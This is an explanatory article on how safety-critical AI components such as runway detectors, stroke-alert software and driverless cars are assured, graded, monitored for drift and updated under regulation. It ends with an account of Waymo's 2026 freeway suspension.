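- A *behaviour monitor* checks the AI's outputs against fixed limits. It can reject an impossible steering angle, but an empty road is a perfectly possible output even when someone is standing on it.

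Adelard advises against relying heavily on software that detects unfamiliar inputs, and suggests changing the surroundings where practical. Extra lamps and a light meter in a warehouse would help a robot's camera more than a second network meant to recognise dim images.

Bloomfield and Rushby accept that a monitor for perception may itself need AI, but they want it to be different from the AI it checks and demonstrably more reliable. Dividing the operational design domain into small parts can make this easier, because each part needs only a simple model. But developers still have to demonstrate the reliability of another trained model, with the same limits of testing.

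A monitor can sometimes do without AI by performing a simpler task than the system it checks. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026), a paper on run-time assurance for autonomous systems, cites Perception Simplex, in which a conventional program uses lidar measurements to check for obstacles that a neural network has missed. The program doesn't need to distinguish a child from a dustbin, only to detect that something solid is in the way. Its developers could work out which obstacles it can detect, which nobody can do for the network. Such a program could stop a car in front of a pedestrian, but it can't predict that someone on the pavement is about to step out.

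Bloomfield and Rushby therefore leave some room for the approach they criticise, trying to make the AI itself trustworthy. Where the monitor has independent information, they can reasonably require little of the model. For a driverless car in a crowded street, part of the safety argument will have to rest on trained models, although the layers around them reduce that part.

### EASA's safety risk mitigation

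EASA gives these safeguards a limited role in Issue 02 of its concept paper, under the name *safety risk mitigation*. It expects that developers may be unable to open the "AI black box" far enough to meet every objective. Under objective SRM-01, developers first define all the other assurance work and then decide whether the remaining gaps call for an extra layer of protection. They consider how fully they have met the learning assurance and explainability objectives, any in-service experience, the AI level, and how critical the component is.

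Objective SRM-02 requires them to provide that protection. EASA mainly suggests the Simplex pattern, in which a monitor checks the model's output and, if necessary, switches from the AI system to a conventional backup. Where it makes sense, the user may also get a switch to turn off a function whose errors are distracting. This would help a pilot if the runway outline on the display flickered, but not if the outline was steady and in the wrong place.

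Developers may use these safeguards only to make up for gaps in learning assurance and explainability. For example, if they cannot prove that a runway detector is stable for every possible image, they could add a monitor that rejects sudden jumps in the runway's position. They could not use that monitor to excuse an incomplete hazard analysis. This limit makes sense because engineers can't specify a check for a hazard nobody has identified.

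EASA asks that a safeguard's protection match the remaining risk, but gives no formula for how large a gap a safeguard can fill. It also requires developers to include the safeguard in the safety assessment and, if necessary, to set requirements for its independence from the AI. For the landing monitor, that assessment should identify the shared camera.

#### Levels inside and outside the constituent

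Aviation also has a form of decomposition. If a catastrophe can happen only when two independent components both go wrong, ARP4754B lets developers assign DAL A to one and DAL C to the other, or DAL B to both. Developers could therefore pair a conventional monitor at DAL A with a runway detector at DAL C, the highest level EASA initially accepts for a trained model in an aircraft. Assigning DAL B to both would put the detector above that limit.

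Issue 02 does not allow such a reduction for items inside a machine-learning constituent. For example, developers can't lower the level of two networks in one constituent by arguing that they check each other. EASA intends to revisit the rule once it has more experience, but two networks that share their data processing would be unlikely to count as independent anyway. The safety analysis may still assign different levels to separate constituents in the same system, so where developers draw the boundaries between constituents can affect the level each must meet.

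The draft third issue may change both rules. Besides proposing a one-step reduction for a net safety benefit, the draft uses safety risk mitigation to manage the dangers of advanced automation with little or no direct human oversight, according to *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm*. At those levels of automation, the safeguard would have to do more than fill gaps in the evidence about a model, because no pilot would be there to notice what it missed.

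## From evidence to a verdict: assurance cases and combined trust grades

By the end of a project, the developers of a runway detector have test results, training records, a monitor and a list of things they could not verify. Somebody then has to decide whether all this is enough for the required level. The developers can use an assurance case to argue that it is, or an assessor can score the system on several qualities and combine the scores into a grade.

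### A small assurance case

An assurance case, such as the one UL 4600 requires for driverless cars, starts with a claim about safety and breaks it into smaller claims until evidence can support each one directly. It also states the assumptions behind each step.

In 2021 the University of York published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a method for the part of the case that deals with a trained model. It has six stages: scoping, safety requirements, data, learning, verification and deployment. At each stage, developers fill in a ready-made argument pattern with their own claims and evidence. The makers of SMIRK, the pedestrian emergency brake that runs in a simulator, built their safety case this way.

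In the scoping stage, the developers define what the component does, where it will operate and which safety requirement it inherits from the wider system. For a detector that outlines the runway on a pilot's display, the resulting claim might be that, within the detector's declared conditions, the outline is more than ten metres out of place on at most one approach in 1,000. The other five stages supply the argument for this claim.

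| Stage | Claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | If every corner is within three pixels, the outline is within ten metres | Calculation from the camera's geometry | The camera stays aligned |
| Data | The images cover the declared conditions and have correct labels | Counts for each condition, checks on a sample of labels | The airline's airports resemble those in the images |
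| Learning | The developers chose a suitable model and trained it properly | Training records, comparison with other models | The records are complete |
| Verification | The model meets the three-pixel limit often enough on new approaches | 3,000 approaches without a miss | The approaches are independent |
| Deployment | The model on the aircraft behaves like the one they tested | The main tests, repeated on the aircraft's computer | Every aircraft has the same camera |

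Under AMLAS, the people who train the model do not have access to the verification data. If the model fails verification, the developers return to an earlier stage, perhaps to collect more images.

The table helps reviewers see what each piece of evidence depends on, which they could easily miss in separate reports.

The main claim also has to be specific enough to disprove. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) proposes the same top claim for every AI system, that within its defined scope it will achieve its intended outcomes without unacceptable risks. To test this claim, developers would have to replace "unacceptable" with something like ten metres and one approach in 1,000.

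### Looking for reasons to doubt the case

Bloomfield and Rushby (2020), in *Assurance 2.0*, propose a stricter kind of assurance case in which each step should be deductive, meaning that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be true. The runway case does not pass this test yet, because all five claims could be true and a cracked lens could still make the outline wrong. The developers need a further claim that the five cover everything that could displace the outline, and evidence for it.

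Developers want their system to pass, so they tend to notice evidence in its favour. Assurance 2.0 counters this by searching for *defeaters*, reasons to doubt some part of the case. A reviewer might find that two airports on the airline's route list get snow, but none of the images show any. The claim about the data then counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, including the top-level claim. The developers can show that the doubt is mistaken, collect snowy images, or rule out landings in snow. If a small doubt remains, someone has to accept it explicitly as a residual doubt.

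Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, applied Assurance 2.0 to an argument that an AI model could not help people carry out serious cyberattacks. They suggest three rounds of criticism, by the team itself, by colleagues from other teams and by external reviewers. They compare this to a trial, in which the defence and the prosecution are both biased but correct each other. As evidence that external reviewers help, they cite a missile defence system that such reviewers found could launch by accident. One of the reviewers said they found the problem partly because they had no desire to confirm that the system was safe.

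### Ways to express confidence

Assessors can describe their confidence in words such as "high" or "moderate". This avoids false precision, but people use the words differently. Assessors can also count doubts. *How do practitioners gain confidence in assurance cases?* (2024) describes a notation in which 8|10 means that developers have resolved eight of the ten recorded doubts. The count does not show how serious the other two are, and a team could improve it by recording and resolving trivial doubts.

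A probability is more exact, but the same probability can rest on very different amounts of evidence. Suppose two teams both say they are 90% confident that any given label in their test set is correct. One team checked eight labels and found no mistakes, while the other checked 98 and found nine.

*Subjective logic*, which the computer scientist Audun Jøsang developed in the 1990s, keeps these cases apart. It divides an opinion into belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which always add up to 1. With r results in favour of a claim and s against it, a common rule is:

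belief = r / (r + s + 2)

disbelief = s / (r + s + 2)

uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

To get a single probability, an assessor with no reason to lean either way adds half of the uncertainty to the belief.

| Labels checked | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, all correct | 0.80 | 0 | 0.20 | 90% |
| 98, of which 89 correct | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 90% |

One team needs to check more labels, while the other already knows that about one label in eleven is wrong and needs to correct the errors. Subjective logic also has rules for combining opinions, so a large uncertainty about the labels would still be visible in the opinion about the main claim. However, the formulas require evidence that can be counted, so when the evidence is a training record or a reviewer's opinion, somebody has to choose the three numbers by judgement.

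### Combining confidence in the runway case

Suppose the engineers are 98% confident in the claim about requirements, 90% in the one about data, 99% in learning, 95% in verification and 97% in deployment. If the claims are independent, the probability that all five are true is the product:

0.98 × 0.90 × 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.97 ≈ 0.80

Assurance 2.0 also offers a more cautious method, which adds up the doubts:

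1 − (0.02 + 0.10 + 0.01 + 0.05 + 0.03) = 0.79

This is a lower limit, and it holds even if the claims are not independent. The two methods give similar answers when the doubts are small.

The 80% is the engineers' confidence in the case, not the share of approaches on which the detector works. But the remaining doubt affects how many errors a crew should expect. If the detector displaces the outline once in 1,000 approaches when the case is right, and once in 100 when it is wrong, the expected rate is:

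0.8 × 0.001 + 0.2 × 0.01 = 0.0028

That is nearly three times the rate in the claim, and most of it comes from the possibility that the case is wrong.

Barrett and colleagues show how much confidence each part of a safety case needs if the whole is to be trusted. One part of their cyberattack case states that the developer could take its model offline within seven days of a new kind of AI-enabled attack, with one day to detect the attack, five to update the safety case and one to shut the model down. For illustration, they assumed 60%, 90% and 80% confidence in the evidence for these steps, and also assigned figures to the four justifications that connect the evidence to the conclusion. Multiplying all seven figures gave an overall confidence of about 20%, and adding up the doubts instead gave zero. To reach 95% overall, the developer would need about 99.3% confidence in each of the seven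 parts, and these covered only a fragment of the full case. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident of detecting a new kind of attack within a day.

#### How the numbers can hide doubt

A result can look precise even when the person who chose the inputs knew little about them. Barrett and colleagues tried to make the inputs less arbitrary by having language models act as a panel of experts in a variant of the Delphi method. In this method, experts give estimates and reasons, see each other's answers and revise their own. Others can repeat the exercise, unlike one engineer's hunch. But language models trained on similar text may make the same mistake, and repeating the exercise would then reproduce it.

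The arithmetic also lowers the score for thorough work. Suppose the developers replace the claim about data, in which they had 90% confidence, with ten narrower claims, each with 98% confidence. The product of the ten is 82%, even though the case is now clearer and better supported. Bloomfield and Rushby allow assessors to adjust the figures by hand to correct for this. Such an adjustment may be reasonable, but an assessor under pressure to approve a system could use it to reach almost any result.

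Bloomfield and Rushby are also cautious about the numbers and, according to Barrett and colleagues, recommend probabilities mainly for less critical systems. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which uses Bloomfield and Rushby's method, restates their view that no single measurement can capture confidence, and that an assessor should consider the argument for the system, the attempts to defeat it and the doubts that remain.

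The figures are more useful for comparing parts of a case than for approving the whole. In the runway example, the data account for 10 of the 21 percentage points of doubt, so the developers should work on the images next. That advice would hold even if every figure were wrong by a few points.

### The T0 to T5 levels for robots

Combined grades are meant for people who may not want to read long arguments, such as an airline choosing between two products. In July 2026, researchers at the company Xspark AI and several universities in mainland China and Hong Kong proposed a scale for *embodied* AI, which acts in the physical world through a robot or vehicle. Their paper, *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), sets out six levels, each including the requirements of the levels below it.

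| Level | What the developers must be able to support with evidence |
|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing yet. A demonstration may look good, but failures, resets or remote control may have gone unreported |
| T1 | Narrow, mostly predefined behaviour, with independent limits on speed, force and workspace, and constant human supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills, with monitoring and a controlled stop after known faults. A person must still be able to take over in time |
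| T3 | A complete task in validated conditions. The robot must notice when it is leaving those conditions and slow down, recover or ask for help before it is too late |
| T4 | Several tasks or combinations of skills. The robot handles foreseeable failures without immediate human help, and losing a model or a network connection does not disable its local protection |
| T5 | The same, while tasks, models and conditions change, with a controlled process for deciding whether the old evidence still applies |

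A level applies only to a particular combination of robot, task, environment, division of authority and body of evidence, so it would be inaccurate to advertise a machine as "a T3 robot". For example, a warehouse robot might be at T3 when it moves boxes of a known size along validated aisles, and at T0 when it hands glass bottles to shoppers.

Assessors look at five things: how well the robot does its job, how much risk remains, how dependable the hardware and fallbacks are, how strong the evidence is, and how well the operator supervises and controls the robot in use. The robot's trust level can be no higher than the weakest safety-critical factor allows. A robot with a very capable model therefore stays at T1 or T2 if its monitoring or fallback is poor.

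The scale has no numerical thresholds. Each industry would have to decide how much risk is acceptable and what evidence to require, so T3 could mean different things in different industries. The levels also combine the strength of the evidence with the breadth of the job. The definitions place a machine that repeats one predefined movement at T1, even if it has twenty years of excellent records. Yet the paper also allows that a narrow industrial system could reach T4 in a tightly controlled setting. A buyer who sees "T1" cannot tell whether the evidence is weak or the job is narrow. Separate grades for authority and evidence would avoid this confusion.

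### Labels, catalogues and a railway proposal

The German engineering association VDE (2022) described a scale from A to G, modelled on household energy labels, on which buyers could compare AI systems. The resulting specification, VDE SPEC 90012, gives a product five letter grades, one each for transparency, accountability, privacy, fairness and reliability. *VCIO based description of systems for AI trustworthiness characterisation* (Hauschke and Hildebrandt, 2022) explains how assessors arrive at the grades. Each of the five values has several criteria, each criterion has several indicators, and each indicator has descriptions of what earns an A, a B and so on.

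The label is deliberately independent of risk and has no minimum grades, although a buyer can set them. A film recommender and a runway detector could both get a C for reliability, which might be adequate for the recommender but alarming for the detector. In safety engineering terms, the label records something like an achieved level, with no required level to compare it with.

*Guideline for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), the assessment catalogue from Germany's Fraunhofer institute for intelligent analysis, starts from the possible damage instead. Assessors rate the need for protection as low, medium or high in six areas: fairness, autonomy and control, transparency, reliability, safety and security, and data protection. They may skip any area rated low, but reliability can never be rated low, because a system whose errors did not matter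 at all might as well give random answers. For a runway detector, the need for protection would probably be low for fairness and high for reliability.

For each remaining area, the developers analyse the risks, set their own criteria and describe the measures they have taken. The assessor then writes a judgement of the whole system. No formula combines the six areas, because improving one can harm another. For example, publishing more about how a model works makes it more transparent but may help attackers. A system that misses a criterion can still pass if the gap is small and the developers can show that it was unavoidable. This allows assessors to use good judgement, but two assessors could reach opposite conclusions. *A Comprehensive Framework for Ensuring the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Brunner, Frischknecht-Gruber and colleagues, 2023) keeps the six areas and adds separate requirements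 for the data.

A newer German standard draws on both schemes. OECD's *MISSION KI* page describes how organisations first rate the need for protection and then grade their system from A to D on each criterion. Each criterion has its own minimum grade, and a high need for protection requires an A. The standard therefore compares required and achieved levels, which the VDE label does not do. But it is voluntary and covers only AI below the EU AI Act's high-risk threshold, so it is not meant for components like a runway detector.

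Railway engineers may be able to extend their existing risk assessment process to AI. Their standard, EN 50126, defines risk broadly enough to cover reliability, availability and maintainability as well as safety. Ladj and Boussif (2025), in *Towards AI trustworthiness assessment framework for railway applications*, propose widening that definition to include harms such as discrimination and loss of privacy. Engineers would assess risks at four levels: the organisation, the application, the component and the model. For a driverless train, they might start with the risk of hitting something on the track, derive requirements for the object detector, and then derive requirements for the accuracy of its neural network and the balance of its training images.

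Ladj and Boussif do not yet say which risks would be acceptable. Deciding this will be harder than it was for safety alone, because railways have long experience of deciding how rare a collision must be but very little of deciding how much unfairness a passenger system may cause.

| Scheme | Result | How assessors combine the findings | Minimum linked to possible harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| T0 to T5 | One level | Weakest safety-critical area sets the limit | Left to each industry |
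| VDE SPEC 90012 | Five letters | Rounded averages, with some overriding indicators | No |
| Fraunhofer catalogue | Written judgement | Argument across six areas | Yes, but developers set the criteria |
| MISSION KI | Pass or fail | Every criterion must reach its minimum | Yes |
| Railway proposal | Risks accepted or reduced | Not yet worked out | Not yet set |

### How an average hides a weakness

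VDE SPEC 90012 converts the letters to numbers, from 0 for an A to 6 for a G. Assessors average the indicators to grade a criterion, round the result, and then average the criteria to grade the value. A half rounds towards the worse letter.

One of the two criteria for reliability covers design and has eight indicators, including whether technical documentation exists and whether users know how long security updates will continue. Suppose a runway detector gets an F for robustness because glare often defeats it, and an A on the other seven indicators. With A counted as 0 and F as 5, the average is 5/8, which rounds to 1, or a B. The detector gets a B for reliable design partly because its A for documentation helps offset the F for robustness.

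The specification guards against this by making some indicators *negative anchors*, which means that a G on one of them gives the whole criterion a G. But an F on the same indicator is only averaged with the other grades, so a small difference in an assessor's opinion of the detector could move the criterion from B to G. The safeguard is also weaker at the next step, because no anchors apply when assessors average the criteria. If the detector gets a G for design and an A for operation, its grade for reliability is D, the middle of the scale, although it has completely failed a necessary condition.

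A weakest-link rule takes the worst grade instead. The three invented detectors below all get a C on average.

| | Robustness | Data | Monitoring | Documentation | Average | Weakest link |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector 1 | F | B | A | A | C | F |
| Detector 2 | C | C | C | C | C | C |
| Detector 3 | B | B | B | F | C | F |

The weakest-link rule exposes the glare problem in Detector 1. But it gives the same F to Detector 3, which works well but has a badly written manual. If the rule covers only the safety-critical qualities, as on the T0 to T5 scale, and documentation is not one of them, the grades become F, C and B, which is probably the order a pilot would choose. Somebody has to decide in advance which qualities are critical, and that depends on how the detector is used. The manual would be critical if it contained the only warning to crews not to use the detector in fog.

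Using the worst grade as the overall grade also makes the result sensitive to the assessor's mistakes. Suppose a system deserves a B on ten qualities, and the assessor independently has a 5% chance of underrating each one. The chance of at least one mistake is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%, and a single mistake lowers the overall grade. It would barely change an average. Underrating a safety-critical component is usually better than overrating it, because the extra expense matters less than the risk of deaths.

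Both rules also ignore common-cause failures, such as glare that makes Detector 2 and its monitor fail together. Reviewers can at least raise this problem in an assurance case.

*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity in the European AI Act* (2026) accepts that weights and combining rules will vary with the use, and asks developers to declare and justify them in a standard format. Publishing the separate grades next to the combined one would help even more, because a buyer could then see any F among them.

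### Checking grades against failures

A grade is useful if systems with better grades later fail less often in similar use. Aviation's software levels have decades of accident investigations behind them. The newer schemes are at a much earlier stage. Ladj and Boussif list validation on real applications, such as obstacle detection and track inspection, as future work. The OECD catalogue has no use cases for MISSION KI yet, and the T0 to T5 levels are only a few months old.

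A check would be fairly simple for minor failures. Suppose 100 delivery robots with a B for reliability and 100 with a D each work for 1,000 hours on similar routes. If the B robots get stuck once in 1,000 hours and the D robots twice, operators will record about 100 incidents in one group and 200 in the other, which is a clear difference. But if the B robots seriously injure someone once in a million hours and the D robots twice, we would expect 0.1 and 0.2 serious injuries, so most likely neither group will seriously injure anyone. Researchers would have to start with stuck robots and near misses, and then find out whether these predict injuries.

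They would also need to record how much the robots worked and where. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* warns that a lack of recorded harm may be due to limited use, cautious operators, incomplete reporting or luck. Operators may also give the hardest jobs to the best-graded robots, which would make those grades look worse than they are.

### Safety levels for frontier models

Frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models, also use levels, but they base them mainly on what a model can do. Anthropic modelled its first AI Safety Levels, in 2023, on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. If tests show that a model could substantially help someone make a biological weapon, for example, the company has to apply stronger safeguards before releasing it. Developers have borrowed from older schemes the idea that greater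 possible harm calls for stricter measures, and some now write safety cases, but they have borrowed much less of the detail. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' published policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8% to 34%, with a median of 18%, and every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. These are combined grades, with the weaknesses of any weighted score, and they measure written commitments, so a company's actual practice may be better or worse. The criticism about risk tolerance does not depend on the weights, because without a stated tolerance nobody can work out how strong the safeguards at each level need to be. Barrett and colleagues point out that frontier developers have no equivalent of ISO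 26262 or DO-178C and must decide for themselves how much assurance is enough.

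## Keeping, raising and lowering a level after approval

Assessors approve an AI component on evidence about one version of it, used in stated conditions by people who rely on it in an expected way. All of these can change without any fault in the product. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* lists changes in hardware, software, calibration, human behaviour and the scope of the task among the reasons a well-supported claim can stop being valid in use.

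After the stroke-alert tool is approved, the hospital might buy a CT scanner whose images are noisier than those in the training set, or the maker might release a retrained version that misses a kind of blockage the old one found. Either change would lower the achieved level. Even if the scans and the model stay the same, the night radiologist might, after a year of good alerts, stop opening unflagged scans until morning. That habit would raise the required level, because the model's errors would then do more harm. Under IEC 62304, it could move the software from Class A to Class C.

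### The monitoring loop

A runtime monitor can stop a single bad output within moments, but engineers also have to examine weeks or months of records to find out whether an approval still holds. EASA calls this *continuous safety assessment*, and Issue 02 of its concept paper divides it into three duties. Under objective SA-02, developers identify the data that the system must record in service. Under SA-03, they choose metrics, target values, thresholds and evaluation periods in advance to check whether the design assumptions still hold. Under provision ORG-03, the organisation then carries out the assessment, using operational data and reports of events in service.

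EASA's objectives don't apply to hospitals, but the maker of the stroke tool could organise its monitoring in the same way. The figures here are invented.

| What the hospital records | Expected | Threshold | Who reviews it | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise in each image | The same average as in the test scans | A day's average more than three standard errors away | The hospital's imaging physicist | Find the cause and check a sample of recent scans |
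| Blockages that the radiologist found and the model missed | 10 in 100 | 17 in 100 | The maker's safety team and the head of radiology | Switch off the alerts until the maker has found the cause |
| Waiting time of unflagged scans | 10 minutes | A weekly average above 20 minutes | The head of radiology | Change the queue or the display |

The waiting time is included because it can show a change in the radiologist's habits, which no measurement of the model would reveal. The maker should commit to all three thresholds before release, because people who have paid for a tool and got used to it can explain away almost any bad month. The reviewers also need the authority to switch the alerts off.

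Regulators may not notice a slow decline in a system's performance by themselves. *AEGIS*, a proposal for governing medical AI after approval, points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual degradation, because it is not a reportable event. By June 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,500 devices that use machine learning. Its 2025 draft guidance on such devices discusses plans for detecting drift, as *From Bench to Bedside* notes. In its September 2026 paper, EASA suggests that aviation authorities ask how a company will detect and manage drift, misuse and falling performance after deployment.

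### How long a drift alarm takes

Suppose the hospital scans 20 patients a day for suspected stroke, and two of them have a blocked artery. When it starts using the new scanner, the model begins to miss 20% of blockages instead of 10%.

The new images are noisier by one standard deviation, roughly the usual difference between one scan and another. An average of 20 scans varies less than a single scan by a factor of √20, or about 4.5. The day's average is therefore about 4.5 standard errors from its expected value, well past the threshold of three, so the noise alarm will probably go off on the first day.

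The alarm for missed blockages takes far longer because the hospital needs 50 days to collect 100 blockages. The model will miss about 20 of them.

| | Image noise | Missed blockages |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence per day | 20 scans | 2 blockages |
| Time between checks | 1 day | 50 days |
| Chance of an alarm at the first check after the change | 93% | 81% |
| Average time between false alarms | About a year | Six to seven years |

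Even if the alarm goes off at the first check, the model will already have missed ten more blockages than it would have with the old scanner. If one missed blockage in ten leaves a patient with a worse disability, as in the earlier example, one extra patient will have been harmed. In about one case in five, the first check misses the problem by chance, and the problem continues for at least another 50 days. A lower threshold would catch more of these cases but cause more false alarms.

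The noise alarm is quick because every scan counts towards it, but it detects only a change in the images. The new scanner might have made them noisier without affecting the model. The alarm would also not go off if the hospital began to admit more patients with blockages in small branches, which the model finds less often, because their images would be no noisier. The hospital therefore only investigates after a breach, but switches off the alerts if the model misses too many blockages.

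Combining the records of ten similar hospitals would give the maker 100 blockages in five days. But if only one of the ten has a new scanner, the combined miss rate rises from 10% to just 11%, and the alarm would go off for about one batch in 20. So the maker also has to look at each hospital separately.

The count of missed blockages also depends on the radiologist noticing them. If the model misses a blockage and "no blockage found" on the screen leads the radiologist to overlook it too, the hospital records a correct result. A second radiologist could re-read a random sample of scans without seeing the model's answer, which would give a more accurate figure but take more time.

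None of this works for very rare failures. The driverless car that may miss one pedestrian in a million encounters would injure people long before its makers had recorded enough misses to estimate the rate. They have to monitor a more frequent event, such as the network failing to detect a pedestrian for several frames after first detecting them, then detecting them again.

### Agreeing on updates in advance

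Retraining the model is the obvious response to drift, but the new version needs its own evidence. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation before making a significant change to a device. Under a *predetermined change control plan*, the FDA reviews planned changes together with the original device, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new submission. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) describes the plan's three parts, and the current version of the guidance dates from August 2025.

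- The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes that the manufacturer plans to make.
- The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test the result against fixed criteria and release the update.
- The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the manufacturer will control the risks.

Suitable changes include retraining to improve accuracy, accepting the same kind of input from a new source, such as another make of scanner, and limited changes that improve performance in a particular group of patients. The manufacturer needs a new submission if the plan does not include a change or the new version does not meet the plan's criteria, according to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*. According to *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies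 in antimicrobial resistance monitoring*, a plan also does not give general permission for a model to keep learning by itself, be given a new intended use or be replaced without restriction.

The maker of the stroke tool might have a plan that allows it to release a version retrained for new scanners if that version finds at least 88% of blockages in fresh scans. If the retrained version finds 86%, the maker cannot release it under the plan, even though the current version now finds only 80%. The hospital would have to do without the alerts or return to the old scanner while the FDA reviewed a new submission. That would be bad for patients, but without a firm criterion the maker could justify almost any update by comparing it with a version that had already deteriorated.

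One example is Fibresolve, software that helps doctors diagnose idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a disease that scars the lungs. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* reports an update made under a plan that the FDA had authorised with the original device. No patient's data could appear in both the training and test sets. The new version had to meet the same statistical targets as the original for sensitivity (how well it recognises patients with the disease) and specificity (how well it clears those without it). Its developers also had to confirm that, within subgroups of patients, it was not worse than the previous version by more than an agreed margin.

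Using both comparisons prevents a gradual decline. If a plan let each version's detection rate fall two percentage points below the previous version's, five updates could reduce the rate from 90% to 80% without any of them failing. The original targets set a minimum, and the subgroup tests catch an update that improves the average but performs worse for a minority.

Such plans are still uncommon. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* counted them in 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024, and 15 of those 28 were in radiology. The count does not show how many manufacturers had used their plans.

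#### Substantial changes under EU law

The EU's AI Act has a similar exception but gives much less detail. After a *substantial modification*, the provider of a high-risk system must repeat the conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements. A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan it in the original assessment and it affects compliance or changes the system's intended purpose. Changes that the provider defined and documented in advance do not count as substantial.

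*Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define those changes. "Retraining on images from new scanners" might be enough, or the provider might need to name the scanners and state the acceptable error rates. EU medical device law also lacks a direct equivalent. Its guidance on significant changes covers devices with older certificates during the transition to the current rules. For other devices, manufacturers handle changes through their quality systems and the outside body that certifies the device. A company could therefore get FDA approval for a detailed plan and still have to ask its European certifier to consider the same update separately.

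### Raising a level on experience

Developers can also use operating experience to argue for a higher level. Shadow operation is the safest way to begin, since nobody uses the component's outputs yet. An airline with 100 approaches a day could run a runway detector this way for a month and collect 3,000 approaches. By the rule of three, a month without errors would support a claim that the detector makes less than one error in 1,000 approaches, if the approaches were varied enough.

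This is better evidence for a claim about individual answers than for a claim about control. The camera recorded only what it saw while the pilot was flying. If the detector had steered the aircraft ten metres to the left, the next images would have been different from those in the recording. Developers need a simulator, or flights with a pilot ready to take over, to find out whether the detector would have corrected its mistake or made it worse.

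Some standards also give credit for a good service history. ISO 26262 allows a *proven in use* argument, in which a car maker relies on the record of a component already on the road. For ASIL D, the component needs about 1.2 billion hours of service without an observable incident, which is enough to conclude with 70% confidence that the incident rate is below one in a billion hours. ASIL A requires only 12 million hours. A million cars that each run for 300 hours a year would accumulate the hours needed for ASIL D in four years.

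The argument holds only if the component stays the same. If the car maker retrains its pedestrian detector every three months, each version accumulates only 75 million hours, which is enough for ASIL A but not for B, C or D. The argument also requires the manufacturer to learn about incidents. A driver who brakes after the detector has missed someone may never report it, so 75 million hours without a report can include many misses.

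#### Releasing in stages

Developers who cannot wait for a long record can limit how many people an unproven version could harm. Suppose a retrained driving model makes a new, serious error in one in 10,000 encounters, and each car in a fleet of 1,000 has 20 encounters a day.

| Cars with the new version | Expected errors in two weeks | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.28 | 24% |
| 100 | 2.8 | 94% |
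| 1,000 | 28 | Almost certain |

A trial on ten cars will probably miss the problem, and a trial on 100 will probably find it after about three errors. If nothing goes wrong on ten cars, the developers would still be unwise to go straight to 1,000.

California law requires a separate permit for each stage of releasing self-driving cars: testing with a driver, testing without one and deployment to the public. According to a California State Assembly paper, 36 companies had a permit to test with a driver, six had received one to test without a driver, and three had received one to deploy without a driver. One company, Cruise, later lost both its deployment permit and its permit for testing without a driver.

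In California, each application must state the operational design domain, and a company needs approval before it expands the area where its cars operate, according to a letter from the state's Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026). The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) enlarged Waymo's permitted area on 21 November 2025, CBS News reported in *California DMV expands permitted areas for Waymo robotaxis*. Waymo also began offering rides on freeways that month.

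The main objection to raising a system's trust level because of its good record is that the record may not apply to a new version or a new place. For example, Waymo's crash comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways, so it cannot show how the cars would respond to a lane closed by cones at freeway speed.

### Waymo's freeway suspension

Waymo's cars began driving into closed freeway lanes in the spring of 2026. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, describes how the company monitored its own cars. A Field Safety Committee reviewed events and could restrict where the cars drove, and a Safety Board decided whether to recall them.

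| 2026 | Events | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 11 and 19 April | In six cases, cars drove past closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix | The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had improved the cars' awareness of closures |
| 18 May | Seven cars drove between cones into lanes under construction in the San Francisco Bay Area | The committee restricted freeway driving the next day, and the board decided on a recall on 8 June |
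| 16 to 29 June | | Waymo updated the software and began to return to freeways on 25 June |
| 1 October to 6 November | Eight more incidents in closed lanes | |
| 9 November | Another three | California barred driverless Waymo cars from freeways on 11 November, and Waymo paused freeway rides nationwide |

According to the report, the software either failed to recognise a construction zone or gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Nothing in the cars had broken, so both possibilities are performance insufficiencies of the kind ISO 21448 covers.

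The events also came in clusters, with five on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. All the cars run much the same software, so if one misreads a closure, others are likely to misread it too, whereas human drivers are less likely to share a mistake. A company that monitors a fleet therefore has to act on the first event or two, before it has enough data for a statistical alarm.

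On 5 November three Waymo cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic in San Francisco. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reported that the California DMV found "an imminent hazard to public safety". The DMV's freeway restriction will remain until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. The order covers only California, but Waymo also stopped freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued to test on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel, so it reduced the system's authority without ending its freeway work.

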